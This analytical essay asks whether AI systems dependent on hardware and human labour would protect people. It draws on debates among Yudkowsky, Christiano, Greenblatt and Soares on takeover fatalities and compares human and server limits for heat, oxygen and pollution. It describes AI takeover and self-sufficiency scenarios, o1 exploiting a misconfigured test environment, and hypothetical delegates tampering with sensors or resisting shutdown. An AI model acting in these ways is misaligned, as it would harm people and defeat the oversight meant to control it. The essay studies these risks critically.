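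Ordinary warming already makes data centres harder to cool. In *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry*, an essay in The Ecologist, Herbert Girardet says that cooling can take up to 40 percent of the energy a data centre uses, and he expects this share to grow as the climate warms. An AI delegate that paid the electricity bill would therefore have some reason to prefer a cooler planet, but it might find it cheaper to move its servers somewhere cold than to cut emissions. Girardet mentions that developers are already considering sites in cold regions, on the ocean floor and in space. He doubts that AI systems share the aim of preserving a liveable planet, and notes that their demand for electricity keeps growing and that fossil fuels supply some of it.

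Lovelock's argument gives machines a reason to prevent a planetary disaster that would also kill people. This matters because the greenhouse gases Vermeer's team identified could conceivably cause such a disaster. But the argument gives machines much less reason to prevent moderate warming, and none to prevent hunger, poisoned wells or an epidemic.

### The people who keep the machines running

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI system looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, responds with the economic argument that an AI system which killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well.

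People run the power plants that supply data centres, and when part of the grid breaks, people make and install the replacement. The processors that run AI models last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each stage depends on a few companies in different countries, whose engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and teach it to newcomers on the job. In the solar valley, the panels might go on producing power for years after everyone had died, but nobody would be there to replace a failed inverter.

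A capable AI system might learn these jobs. AI Impacts accepts this, but says that a system which killed everyone before practising would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk but not remove it, because dexterity alone isn't enough to make a computer chip. If the system practised first, people would find it much easier to notice that it was making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals.

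This safeguard is weaker when people want the machines to do the work. In Critch's production web, firms openly automate mines and factories because it is profitable. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, expects companies to train AI systems in the unwritten skills of chip factory workers because automating that work would also be profitable. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, is less sure that it would speed up the factories much. If Cotra is right, people would see the AI systems' practice at this work as ordinary investment, when it should have alarmed them.

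An AI system might not have to replace every worker before people died, either. The remaining fuel would last longer once homes and offices stopped drawing power, and stored processors could run for several years. The system would only need to be confident that it could rebuild the supply chain before those stocks ran out. One reader of the AI Impacts post agreed that a power-seeking system would need an Earth hospitable to people for "more than zero days", but complained that the post did little to work out how many.

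The argument also assumes that the AI system cares about the future and understands what keeps it running. AI Impacts concedes that a system without long-term goals might not mind dooming itself, though it would also have less reason to seize power. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a copy of the same post, described a cruder danger, in which a fairly weak system plays the villain, wrecks communications and power supplies, and later discovers that it needs maintenance and nobody is left to provide it. A delegate with an incomplete objective might do something similar without any malice, for instance by cutting repair crews to meet this year's savings target.

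### Enough workers, for long enough

A delegate that does understand its dependence has an instrumental reason to keep enough workers alive and productive for as long as it needs them. The number of people this covers is uncertain. Cotra suggests that a thousand people might eventually be enough to do the work that millions of robots could not, with an AI system directing them through cameras and earpieces they wore. Lee thinks it would take far more, probably tens of millions. In his example, a robot can do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody still has to be there for the rest. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or thread cables through crawl spaces, and they could not all live in one place.

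Even 80 million workers would be 1 percent of a population of 8 billion. The number of people needed would be larger, because workers need farmers and doctors, and they would also need parents and teachers if the dependence lasted several generations. If each worker needed nine other people, the delegate would have a reason to protect 800 million, which still leaves out 90 percent of the population.

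Lee's scattered workers improve everyone else's chances in one respect. Protecting the workers' air would protect everyone's, as with the shareholders in Critch's story, and the delegate would also need a tolerable climate in many parts of the world. But it could still supply the mining town and let the farming town beyond it go hungry, or send vaccines only to places with a power station.

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Mine owners needed miners, yet many let them breathe dust that ruined their lungs, because other men were waiting for the job. A delegate might likewise tolerate a poison that takes thirty years to kill, since a worker could finish a career before falling ill. It would have no economic reason to care for retired people.

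Workers can widen the protection if they act together. An engineer who keeps a data centre running may have parents in the farming town, and she and her colleagues could refuse to repair anything until the wells were clean. The delegate would then have a reason to protect people it had no use for. Lee hopes people would not tolerate taking orders through an earpiece. But a strike works only if the workers know about the harm and the delegate can neither replace nor coerce them. AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to force or persuade all the necessary people because there are so many of them, spread over a wide area. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* imagined an AI system controlling a fraction of today's population through implants, and expected the most efficient route to self-sufficiency to include keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

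The possibility of a strike also gives the delegate a reason to automate the strikers' jobs. Each job a robot takes over leaves fewer people the delegate must keep healthy, and a system could protect its workers well while it trained their replacements. In another post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well past bare self-sufficiency at which people would be "worse than useless" for mining ore, generating energy or any other measurable physical goal. By then, the need for labour would give a delegate no reason to protect people.

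## The view that a delegate can protect what it does not need

An AI delegate might protect people from dangers it didn't share if it could value them in a way similar to how people value horses. Cars took over most of the work that horses once did, and the number of horses fell dramatically, but horses still exist partly because people enjoy having them around. Nate Soares (2023) used this example in *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain what might keep people alive once machines no longer needed their labour. The owner of a retired horse gets no work out of it and can't catch most of its diseases, but she still pays to feed it.

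Supporters of this view differ on how much the delegate would have to care about people. Here, caring means only that people's survival counts for something when the system chooses between plans. The weaker version holds that very little care would be enough, because a powerful machine civilisation could spare people using a very small share of its resources. The stronger version requires people to make human welfare one of the delegate's main goals.

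### How little care might be enough

Christiano argued for the weaker version in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that AI systems that took over the world would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain would come from building as fast as possible, which would wreck the human habitat. Keeping the Earth livable might delay construction by about a month, which matters very little to a civilisation that goes on to use the resources of other stars.

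A trillionth of humanity's resources would be about $100 a year in total. Christiano thinks people would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AI systems to have messy preferences too. If one of those preferences slightly favoured leaving people alive, it could outweigh the tiny gain from killing them.

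Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar estimate of the resources needed to keep people alive in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He gives an 85 percent chance that AI systems that had seized power would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Together, these imply a roughly 70 percent chance that the motivation exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After some adjustments, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

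Greenblatt then adds deaths from the takeover itself and from systems that actively want to kill people, which brings the chance of extinction to about 25 percent. He expects about 35 percent of people to die in the remaining cases, so the expected share of humanity killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50 percent. Both men are arguing against the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

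People could survive without the Earth staying habitable. Greenblatt notes that a system with a very small motivation might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the system has. Preserving the Earth would take the most, although Greenblatt still expects it to take less than a billionth. A system that had only a slight desire to keep people alive, and no desire to preserve the Earth, would have a reason to choose the shelter.

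### When a low price is still too high

A loss that is tiny for a whole civilisation can be large for one of its members. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster adds almost nothing to the systems' eventual total resources, but it can give one system a much larger share of them. Critch's automated firms face a similar problem when they compete for customers.

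Greenblatt also makes an exception for impatient systems, which would lose much more than a millionth of what they value if they were delayed by a month. An ordinary delegate would be impatient in this sense. A solar farm with a working life of 25 years produces power for 300 months, so if its lease has a fixed end date, a month's delay loses about 0.3 percent of its output, more than 3,000 times the one-millionth threshold. Sparing one orchard might take several percent of a project's budget. The argument that a system can protect others using only a tiny share of its resources is therefore weaker for a delegate with a lease and a deadline than for a system that expects to control a vast future.

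Keeping a person alive can also become more expensive while an AI system cares about them just as much as before. A commenter on Yudkowsky's (2024) essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* imagined a system willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival. A dollar might be enough while air and food are freely available. Once machines are taking the Earth apart, breathable air has to be manufactured and costs more than the system is willing to pay, so it lets the person die.

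### Why a low price does not create care

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues against the claim that superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He supposes that they surround the Sun with collectors to capture its energy. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would mean giving up less than half a billionth of that energy. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks, though he could easily spend it on something he wanted. Yudkowsky's point is that superintelligences could easily spare the sunlight too, but whether they did would depend almost entirely on whether they wanted to.

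The size of the solar system wouldn't matter to an AI system that wanted to keep people alive, because it could do so without using other planets. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes much more sunlight than that, but the Earth still receives enough.

In Soares's account, a completely indifferent system would instead take energy from both the Sun and living things, and would harvest a forest whenever the wood yielded more energy than the harvesting used. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, burning the forest would yield only about ten days' worth of sunlight, and only once, so a system planning for the long term would probably value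 the land more than the trees.

Some people hope that a delegate would be satisfied with a modest amount of energy. Yudkowsky replies that companies have commercial reasons to build AI systems that don't stop early. His example is a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. o1 was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the text. One test of persistence is weak evidence that an AI system would want all the sunlight, but a delegate that searches this hard for cheap land may well find any land its instructions don't protect.

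People might also secure their survival by trading with the machines. In economics, the law of comparative advantage gives a reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries. One needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the less productive one needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, the first works 26 hours and the second works 50. If the first makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours.

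The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't compare the gains from trade with what the stronger country could gain by taking the weaker one's land. Similarly, a horse can do useful work in a world of cars, but that work may be worth less than its hay costs.

Greenblatt gives some weight to the possibility that an AI system would spare people because aliens it meets later might pay for them. Soares finds a version of this plausible in which the system sells the aliens stored scans of human brains. The aliens might revive the people, but nobody in this scenario has a reason to preserve the Earth.

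### Where the two sides disagree

Nobody in this exchange thinks that AI systems would spare people just because doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt writes that everyone would die if AI systems held all the power, didn't care about people, and had no outside incentive to spare them. Soares told his critics several times that his post dealt only with systems that don't care at all. The dispute is mainly about how likely AI systems are to care slightly about people, and whether they would care about people as they are.

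Christiano could accept a chance as low as 50 percent that an AI system would care a little about people, but not as low as 10 percent. Soares thinks that making a highly capable system care even a tiny amount is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. A reader of Greenblatt's notes could not go above 10 to 15 percent, and most of that came from possible dealings with aliens. The reader argued that if training had worked well enough to produce real care for people, it would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a good argument about takeovers, but it doesn't apply to a delegate that people chose to trust, because the delegate's training may have worked.

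Human kindness is the only example available, and the two sides draw different lessons from it. In his post *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares observes that people can often tell when someone doesn't really care about them, so in human society people benefit from caring in a way that others can verify. A delegate that nobody could punish or avoid would not face the same pressure. Christiano has replied elsewhere that AI systems face pressures of their own, because developers select behaviour that people like and train models to imitate people. Soares doubts that a model's skill at sounding caring reveals much about its goals. It is hard to see how either argument leads to a precise probability.

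The disagreement about what the system would care about may matter more for habitability. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI system would care about something resembling humans, but expects it to replace actual people with an improved imitation. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature and might also want to end the suffering of wild animals. If they succeeded, they would change nature deeply, perhaps without asking whether the animals would have agreed.

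In another exchange, Christiano answered that someone who wants to help others normally tries a different approach if they object. Soares replied that people might agree to each change in a series and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. The discussion moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI system might keep people alive and alter them, rather than kill them as he had expected.

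A commenter on Soares's post suggested that AI systems might learn to respect boundaries and leave existing beings alone, without being particularly fond of humans. This would protect people as they are, because the system would have no ideal human to compare them with. It might not protect their surroundings, though, since a delegate could stay on its own side of a farmer's fence and still pump out the groundwater beneath both properties.

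Comments on Yudkowsky's billionaire example also show this difficulty. One commenter pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so a prediction that he would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another replied that he gave to causes he already favoured, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame. Both seem correct. A man may pay to restore a cathedral he doesn't need because he cares about it, but that generosity doesn't help a building he has never thought about.

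### A guardian that does not get sick

The stronger version of the view avoids much of this uncertainty by assuming that people succeed in giving the delegate the right goal. The delegate would then have a reason to protect people for their own sake, even if it needed nothing from them.

Soares, a leading critic of the weaker version, accepts this reasoning and agrees that an AI system doesn't have to share people's dangers to protect them. He writes that if people can make an AI system enjoy having humans around more than whatever it could build from the same materials, then "that sort of AI won't kill you". He doubts that anyone knows how to do this.

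The delegate's goal has to cover more than survival, as an example from the reader of Greenblatt's notes shows. Suppose an AI system counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 unit, values giving people a star to use at 10 units, and values using the star for its own projects at 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be a loss of 8 billion units, so the system would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star, because its own projects are worth 100 times more to it. People would get only the minimum that kept them alive. A delegate that valued welfare would also have to count hunger and bad air as losses, and it is difficult to list all such things.

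Invulnerability can be an advantage if the delegate has the right goal. Suppose an epidemic leaves half of the valley's water engineers too sick to work. A delegate that controls the pumps can keep them running and keep the hospital supplied with power. Afterwards it still has the records that survivors need to find medicines and plant the next crop. In a famine, an official in charge of a grain store has a family to feed and may be too weak to work. The delegate doesn't eat, so it can give all the grain to people.

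The delegate does use electricity, however. In a shortage, its servers compete with the hospital for power, and a good guardian would have to shut down some of its own copies. If the technicians are sick for long enough, the pumps and servers will also start to fail. A delegate that survives every disaster could also act on a slightly wrong idea of human welfare for centuries, whereas a human ruler with bad ideas eventually dies.

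Exposure also gives people information. A planner who lives downwind of abandoned fields starts coughing, even if nobody has thought to measure the dust. A delegate learns about the dust only through an instrument or a complaint. Instruments are better than bodies at detecting some dangers, such as carbon monoxide, which people can't smell. But a body can react to a harm that nobody had thought to monitor, so a delegate without a body would need to ask people regularly how they are and take their answers seriously.

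### Giving machines something to lose

Some researchers would rather make machines vulnerable. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio object that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. They think an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overriding goal. They model this on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their bodies in a state compatible with life, as when a person sweats to avoid overheating.

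Man and Damasio propose machines that draw on soft robotics, the design of robots from flexible materials. Such a machine would monitor its own condition and judge its actions partly by their effect on that condition, much as people use pain and comfort. Man and Damasio expect this to help machines cope with more kinds of environments and perhaps care about what they do. Nerdist quotes their conclusion that even machines with no inner experience in the human sense could show "better-behaved autonomy".

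A machine that cares about its own condition may not care about anyone else's. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a later team that included both men, addressed this gap. They argue that existing work on artificial empathy promotes "sociopathic behaviors" because it teaches machines to recognise feelings or act as if they shared them. They think protecting human welfare requires AI that is both artificially vulnerable and fully empathic.

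Man has since tested part of this idea in simulations. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained several software agents together by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Each agent had to keep its own internal state within healthy limits. In one arrangement, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the researchers linked the two states directly, so that a partner's distress worsened the agent's own state. Across three simple environments, the agents helped each other only when their states were linked.

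*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) reports the same pattern. It adds that agents learned to help as they got better at inferring a partner's state from outward expressions, so they didn't always need direct access to it.

Every agent in these experiments was vulnerable, including those that ignored a partner in trouble. Vulnerability was therefore not enough to make an agent help, and neither was knowing about the partner's distress. The agents helped when the researchers gave them a reason to. The published results don't describe agents that had no needs of their own and were rewarded only for a partner's health, so they don't show whether vulnerability is necessary. The environments were also much simpler than a real valley or planet.

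Animals seem to support the same distinction. An essay on Edge compares sharks and dolphins, which can both feel, though only dolphins feel for others. Dolphins often protect human swimmers, sometimes from sharks. Sharks can be injured or starve, but this vulnerability doesn't make them kind to swimmers. The essay traces dolphins' care to the brain systems that make parents look after their young.

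A linked agent may also help its partner only to end its own discomfort. If it could disconnect the link, it might do that instead. A delegate whose condition worsened whenever air-quality sensors reported pollution could protect the air, or it could tamper with the sensors. A final value for people's health would give it no reason to tamper, because false readings don't make anyone healthier.

A machine would also have to be fragile in the ways that people are. A soft robot might suffer from heat or a torn skin but be indifferent to an influenza epidemic or a failed harvest. To give a delegate a personal stake in all the conditions people need, engineers would have to tie its welfare to oxygen, food, disease and much else. To do that, they would need the same list of human needs they would otherwise have used to write its goals.

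Vulnerability could make a delegate more dangerous. Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of humanity during a takeover, because they would find it harder to win without killing people. He adds that a system that still felt slightly threatened afterwards might kill most people to keep its power. A machine built to preserve itself would also have a new reason to resist being switched off. During a power shortage, it might power its own servers instead of a hospital.

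## Which harms reach people, which reach machines and which reach both

An AI delegate's need to keep its hardware working can protect people only from harms that also threaten that hardware. The amount of protection depends on how much heat, polluted air or lost power people and hardware can each withstand. Engineers publish limits for servers, and physiologists have measured or modelled some of the limits for people, but the two sets of figures often describe different things. For example, a server's temperature limit applies to the air entering the machine, which a cooling system controls, while a farm worker's limit applies to the air in the field.

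### Heat and humidity

People produce heat all the time and have to get rid of it. When the air is hotter than their skin, they depend on sweat, which cools the skin only if it evaporates. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb, measures how far evaporation can cool something. In dry air the water evaporates quickly and the reading falls far below the ordinary air temperature, but at 100 percent humidity nothing evaporates and the two temperatures are equal. The formula for estimating wet-bulb temperature in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* gives about 21 °C for air at 45 °C and 10 percent humidity, and about 35 °C for air at 40 °C and 70 percent humidity.

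In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed that people could survive at most six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. Skin is about that warm, so sweat cannot carry away enough heat, even from a healthy person resting in the shade. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, Sherwood and Huber's climate model suggested that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7 °C before any place passed this limit every year. Later models suggested that 3 to 4 °C might be enough in the Persian Gulf and South Asia. *Who Pays the Heat Debt?*, a 2026 review, adds that weather stations in parts of both regions have already recorded brief episodes close to the limit, and a few above it.

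More recent work puts the limit lower. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* models how age, sun and humidity affect survival. Its limits range from about 25.8 to 34.1 °C wet-bulb for young adults and from about 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older ones. The limits are lowest in hot, dry air, which can heat the body faster than sweating can cool it. A wet-bulb temperature that is survivable in humid air can therefore be fatal in a desert.

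*Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* uses a stricter test: whether someone doing minimal daily activity can keep their core body temperature below 38 °C for six hours. In its simulations, the limit ranged from 33.3 °C wet-bulb in warm, humid air to 20.9 °C in the hottest, driest air. Once the air temperature reached 50 °C, no humidity was low enough to pass the test. A body temperature of 38 °C is a strain but rarely kills, so these limits mark where normal daily life becomes unsustainable, well before people start dying. *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* cites research by Vecellio and colleagues that puts the practical limit for moderate work in humid places at about 30 to 31 °C.

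ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes the temperature limits that server manufacturers generally use. Electronics Cooling gives the maximum allowable air temperature as 32 °C for equipment in class A1 and 35 °C for class A2. Most data centre hardware is in one of these two classes, according to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*. Equipment should still work properly at allowable temperatures, but ASHRAE recommends a narrower range in which it expects the equipment to do best.

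These are ordinary air temperatures, so on paper a server kept out of the outdoor air tolerates less heat than a person, who can walk around outdoors in dry air at 36 °C. Operators use the server's limit to decide how much cooling to install, and that cooling determines how hot it can get outside before the server fails.

Servers are also becoming easier to cool. In June 2026 Nvidia introduced AI servers that can run with liquid coolant as warm as 45 °C, according to Euro.cz's *Vedra, z nichž se potí i datová centra* and Patria.cz's *Vedra testují digitální infrastrukturu*. Patria.cz adds that each extra degree can cut the energy needed for cooling by about 4 percent. A cooling tower, which works by evaporating water, can usually bring coolant to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature. At 35 °C wet-bulb, when a person resting in the shade would eventually die, such a tower could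 supply coolant at perhaps 40 °C, about 5 degrees below the servers' limit.

An AI delegate with a good cooling system could keep working through a summer hot enough to make outdoor work impossible. People can shelter in cooled rooms too, but some of them have to work outside to bring in the harvest and mend the roads.

Heat in poorly cooled buildings can harm both people and machines. During a heatwave in June 2026, the temperature reached a provisional 36.1 °C at Gosport in southern England (Reynolds, *‘Conditions are awful’ inside NHS sites, physician warns amid heatwave*). In nearby Portsmouth, the chillers in Queen Alexandra Hospital's data centre failed, and the hospital had to postpone some appointments and procedures (ServerNews, *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте*, 2026). Doctors elsewhere told the Royal College of Physicians about elderly patients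 on wards as hot as 35 °C. One physician, whose hospital had server problems, said staff had to turn off lights and non-essential computers because they thought they would "lose everything".

IBTimes UK's *NHS Heatwave Crisis* describes scanners and cancer treatment machines failing in the same hot spell, and notes that heat can disable server rooms even when the power supply is stable. Heat affected both patients and computers in these hospitals because neither had enough cooling. An AI system running on the hospital's own servers would have had good reason to want better cooling in the server room, but not necessarily on the wards.

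### Oxygen and Project Natick

Air is about 21 percent oxygen, and most of the rest is nitrogen. Someone who breathes pure nitrogen loses consciousness within about a minute and dies soon afterwards. Computers don't need oxygen, and in humid air it slowly corrodes their metal parts.

Microsoft ran a data centre without oxygen for two years. Its Project Natick tested data centres underwater, where cold seawater would cool them cheaply and they could be close to many users, since more than half of the world's people live within about 190 kilometres of a coast. A first version spent 105 days in the Pacific in 2015. In spring 2018 the team lowered a full-scale version, the Northern Isles, 36 metres to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. It was a watertight steel tube about the size of a shipping container, filled with dry nitrogen and holding 864 servers.

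Nobody could go in to repair Microsoft's underwater servers, and the team monitored them remotely until a crew lifted the tube holding them out of the water on 9 July 2020. Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one eighth the rate of a control group on land.

ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* gives eight failures among 864 servers, and TechRadar gives eight among 855. Both rates are just under 1 percent, which would mean a failure rate on land of about 7.5 percent, or roughly 64 servers in a group of the same size. With so few failures, the count could easily have been five or twelve by chance, but twelve would still be far below 64.

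The team had two main explanations. Nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and no one was inside to bump the components. Microsoft presented both as hypotheses, and Spencer Fowers, one of the researchers, said the team still had to work out "what exactly gives us this benefit". The trial could not separate the two because the tube differed from an ordinary data centre in both ways. The tube was also dry, and its temperature was probably steadier. Filling a room on land with nitrogen and having technicians enter it with breathing equipment would have been a better test of the gas.

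A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* asked whether the servers on land had similar hardware and did a similar amount of work, and whether engineers had built extra protection into the tube because they knew repairs would be difficult. Microsoft's phrase "control group" suggests that the team tried to match the two sets, but it doesn't show how hard each set was working.

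Hundreds of Natick servers ran for two years in a gas that would have killed a person within minutes, and this is true even if the one-eighth figure is badly wrong. An oxygen-free atmosphere would do a server no direct harm and might make it last longer.

Microsoft's undersea servers still depended on people, who need breathable air. The French company Naval Group built the tube that held the servers, and a marine firm in Orkney needed a full day and unusually calm seas to put it in place. The operators took servers that failed early offline instead of repairing them, and for a commercial version they planned to replace all the servers about every five years. Microsoft has since shelved the project.

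### Food, water, disease and radiation

Most people can survive weeks without food and about three days without water. Famine and pathogens have no direct effect on servers, but an epidemic could stop a data centre by leaving too few people well enough to run and supply it.

A drought can threaten both a town and a data centre, because many data centres evaporate water to keep cool. Hale (2026), in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard*, reports that more than half of the world's data centre capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought or water stress. But an operator can choose a cooling system that uses little or no fresh water, as Natick did, while a town has no substitute for drinking water. Lead or arsenic in the water can also poison people at concentrations that would not noticeably affect a heat exchanger.

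Ionising radiation, the kind that reactors and nuclear fallout give off, damages both bodies and chips. The gray measures the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of material. A whole-body dose of roughly 4 grays over a short time kills about half of people who get no treatment. Ordinary commercial chips vary widely, but many still work after tens of grays. A single particle can also change a stored 0 to a 1, an error that servers usually detect and correct.

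Radioactive contamination could kill a district's residents while the servers there kept running. The difference is larger at lower doses, which can cause a cancer that appears twenty years later, after the operator has replaced the servers several times.

### Harms that hit machines first

Some dangers reach machines directly and people mostly through the services they lose. A geomagnetic storm begins when an eruption on the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives electric currents through long power lines, and these currents can overheat transformers or trip the equipment that protects the grid. In March 1989 such a storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. Such storms don't injure people on the ground but can leave them without heating or water. TechTarget's *How extreme weather events affect data* lists them alongside hurricanes and earthquakes as threats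 organisations should plan for.

A server stops almost at once if its power fails and it has no backup. Data centres therefore have batteries and generators, usually diesel ones, which can keep a site running as long as fuel arrives and the engines work. Hurley (2026), in *How data center pros handle a snow day*, describes this work during a snowstorm on the American East Coast in January 2026. At one data centre in North Carolina, three to five technicians brought in food and bedding for 48 hours and inspected the equipment every hour. When the fuel in one line began to thicken in the cold, they restarted the generator to get it flowing again. In Houston, technicians found a leak from frozen pipes before it reached the air conditioning.

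A power cut usually stops unprotected machines before it endangers most people, although someone on a ventilator at home may be in danger within hours. A long blackout harms both. Taps may run dry when the pumps stop, food and medicines spoil, and in winter unheated homes become deadly. People suffer permanent harm first, however, because some may die during the blackout, while a server will normally restart when the electricity returns.

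Protecting the machines can also shift some of the harm to people nearby. During two heatwaves in July 2026, PJM, the grid operator for all or parts of 13 American states and the District of Columbia, asked data centres and other large customers to switch to their own power. This helped avoid blackouts, but residents near large clusters of data centres saw black smoke from the diesel generators (Alexander, 2026, *Heatwaves intensify data centre crisis*).

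Floods and fires destroy both homes and servers, but only people can leave when they get a warning. The climate risk analysis company First Street studied 97 data centre markets and found that 79 percent of world capacity faced an elevated risk from floods, extreme winds or wildfires, according to The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026). The insurer Zurich attributes about a third of its recent losses on American data centres under construction to severe weather. A Zurich executive quoted by Patria.cz says that 64 percent of the capacity now under construction is outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia. Many of the newer locations have more tornadoes and hail.

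Zurich's figure for high exposure covers building sites, so it doesn't show that storms are already wrecking large numbers of working data centres. Fortune's *Cyclone Arnab hits India’s data-center coast* (2026) reports that the cyclone struck in October 2026 where Google, Adani and Airtel plan to invest $15 billion in a very large data centre. The storm damaged roads near the shore, but the companies hadn't yet built the centre.

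The best-documented recent failures mainly involved cooling. In 2022 overheating disabled a London hospital's computer systems. According to ServerNews, the failure cost £1.4 million, delayed patients' care and took six weeks to fix. In May 2026 an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Northern Virginia overheated and lost power, which disrupted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for more than five hours. AWS is the largest cloud provider. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* notes that AWS had not said why the building overheated, so the weather may have played no part.

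*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a sharp rise in both fires and power failures, although part of the rise may be due to growth in the number of data centres. War can cause worse damage. AWS has told customers that it cannot restore data they kept only at certain damaged sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026).

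### Air pollution from powering data centres

The smoke from those diesel generators already harms people but not machines. Generators and fossil-fuelled power stations release PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that can reach deep into the lungs. These particles contribute to heart disease, asthma and early death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats them as harmful at any concentration, so air that meets the legal standard can still make people ill.

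*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*, estimates how much of this harm comes from American data centres. Its current version starts with pollution from the data centres' own generators and from the power stations that supply them. It assumes the generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow, which is close to recent experience in Virginia and Washington State. For the power stations, it divides the grid into 14 regions, calculates the data centres' share of each region's electricity use, and assigns them the same share of the pollution from that region's power stations.

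Han and colleagues put these emissions into COBRA, an EPA model that estimates how pollution spreads from its sources to each county. COBRA uses published medical research to convert the added pollution into numbers of deaths, heart attacks and other illnesses, then assigns each a dollar value.

The estimate for 2023 is about 433 deaths (range 320 to 546) and a total health cost of $6.7 billion. More than 90 percent of that cost comes from the power stations. For 2028 the estimate rises to between 705 and 1,262 deaths and a cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion, depending on how fast data centres grow. Under the high-growth assumption there would also be about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms.

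Han and colleagues call the national health effect of pollution from powering data centres modest. In 2023 its cost was 1.3 percent of the health cost of all fuel burned in American power stations, factories and buildings. But the harm is very uneven. The average household's share was about $47, and in the worst-affected county it was around seven times as much. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where residents breathe pollution from coal-fired stations that supply electricity to data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

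These deaths are modelled, and nobody could trace any one of them to a data centre. Han and colleagues describe COBRA as a screening model, which gives a reasonable first estimate but can't replace a detailed study of one site. Its emission forecasts reflect the regulations of May 2018, so the figures for 2028 could be much too high or much too low. The paper also leaves out most pollution from making the chips.

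Han and colleagues' way of dividing up the pollution is also open to question, because a region's average may be a poor guide to what a new data centre causes. The true harm is larger than the average suggests if the extra demand keeps an old coal station open, and it may be smaller if the owner pays for new solar panels. The study also treats gas turbines on data centre sites as uncommon, which may be going out of date. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports that the turbines at one site created a pollution hotspot across a state border, and it cites a finding by Global Energy Monitor that American gas power proposals tied to data centres nearly doubled in six months.

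Dirty air can do some harm to machines. ASHRAE's *Achieving High Reliability, Energy Efficiency in Data Center Design, Operations* (2021) announced new guidelines, *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments*, which took account of research on how humidity and gaseous pollutants corrode equipment. The guidelines recommend different conditions for sites with low and high levels of pollutants. Operators can hang up small strips of metal, called coupons, and measure how quickly they corrode.

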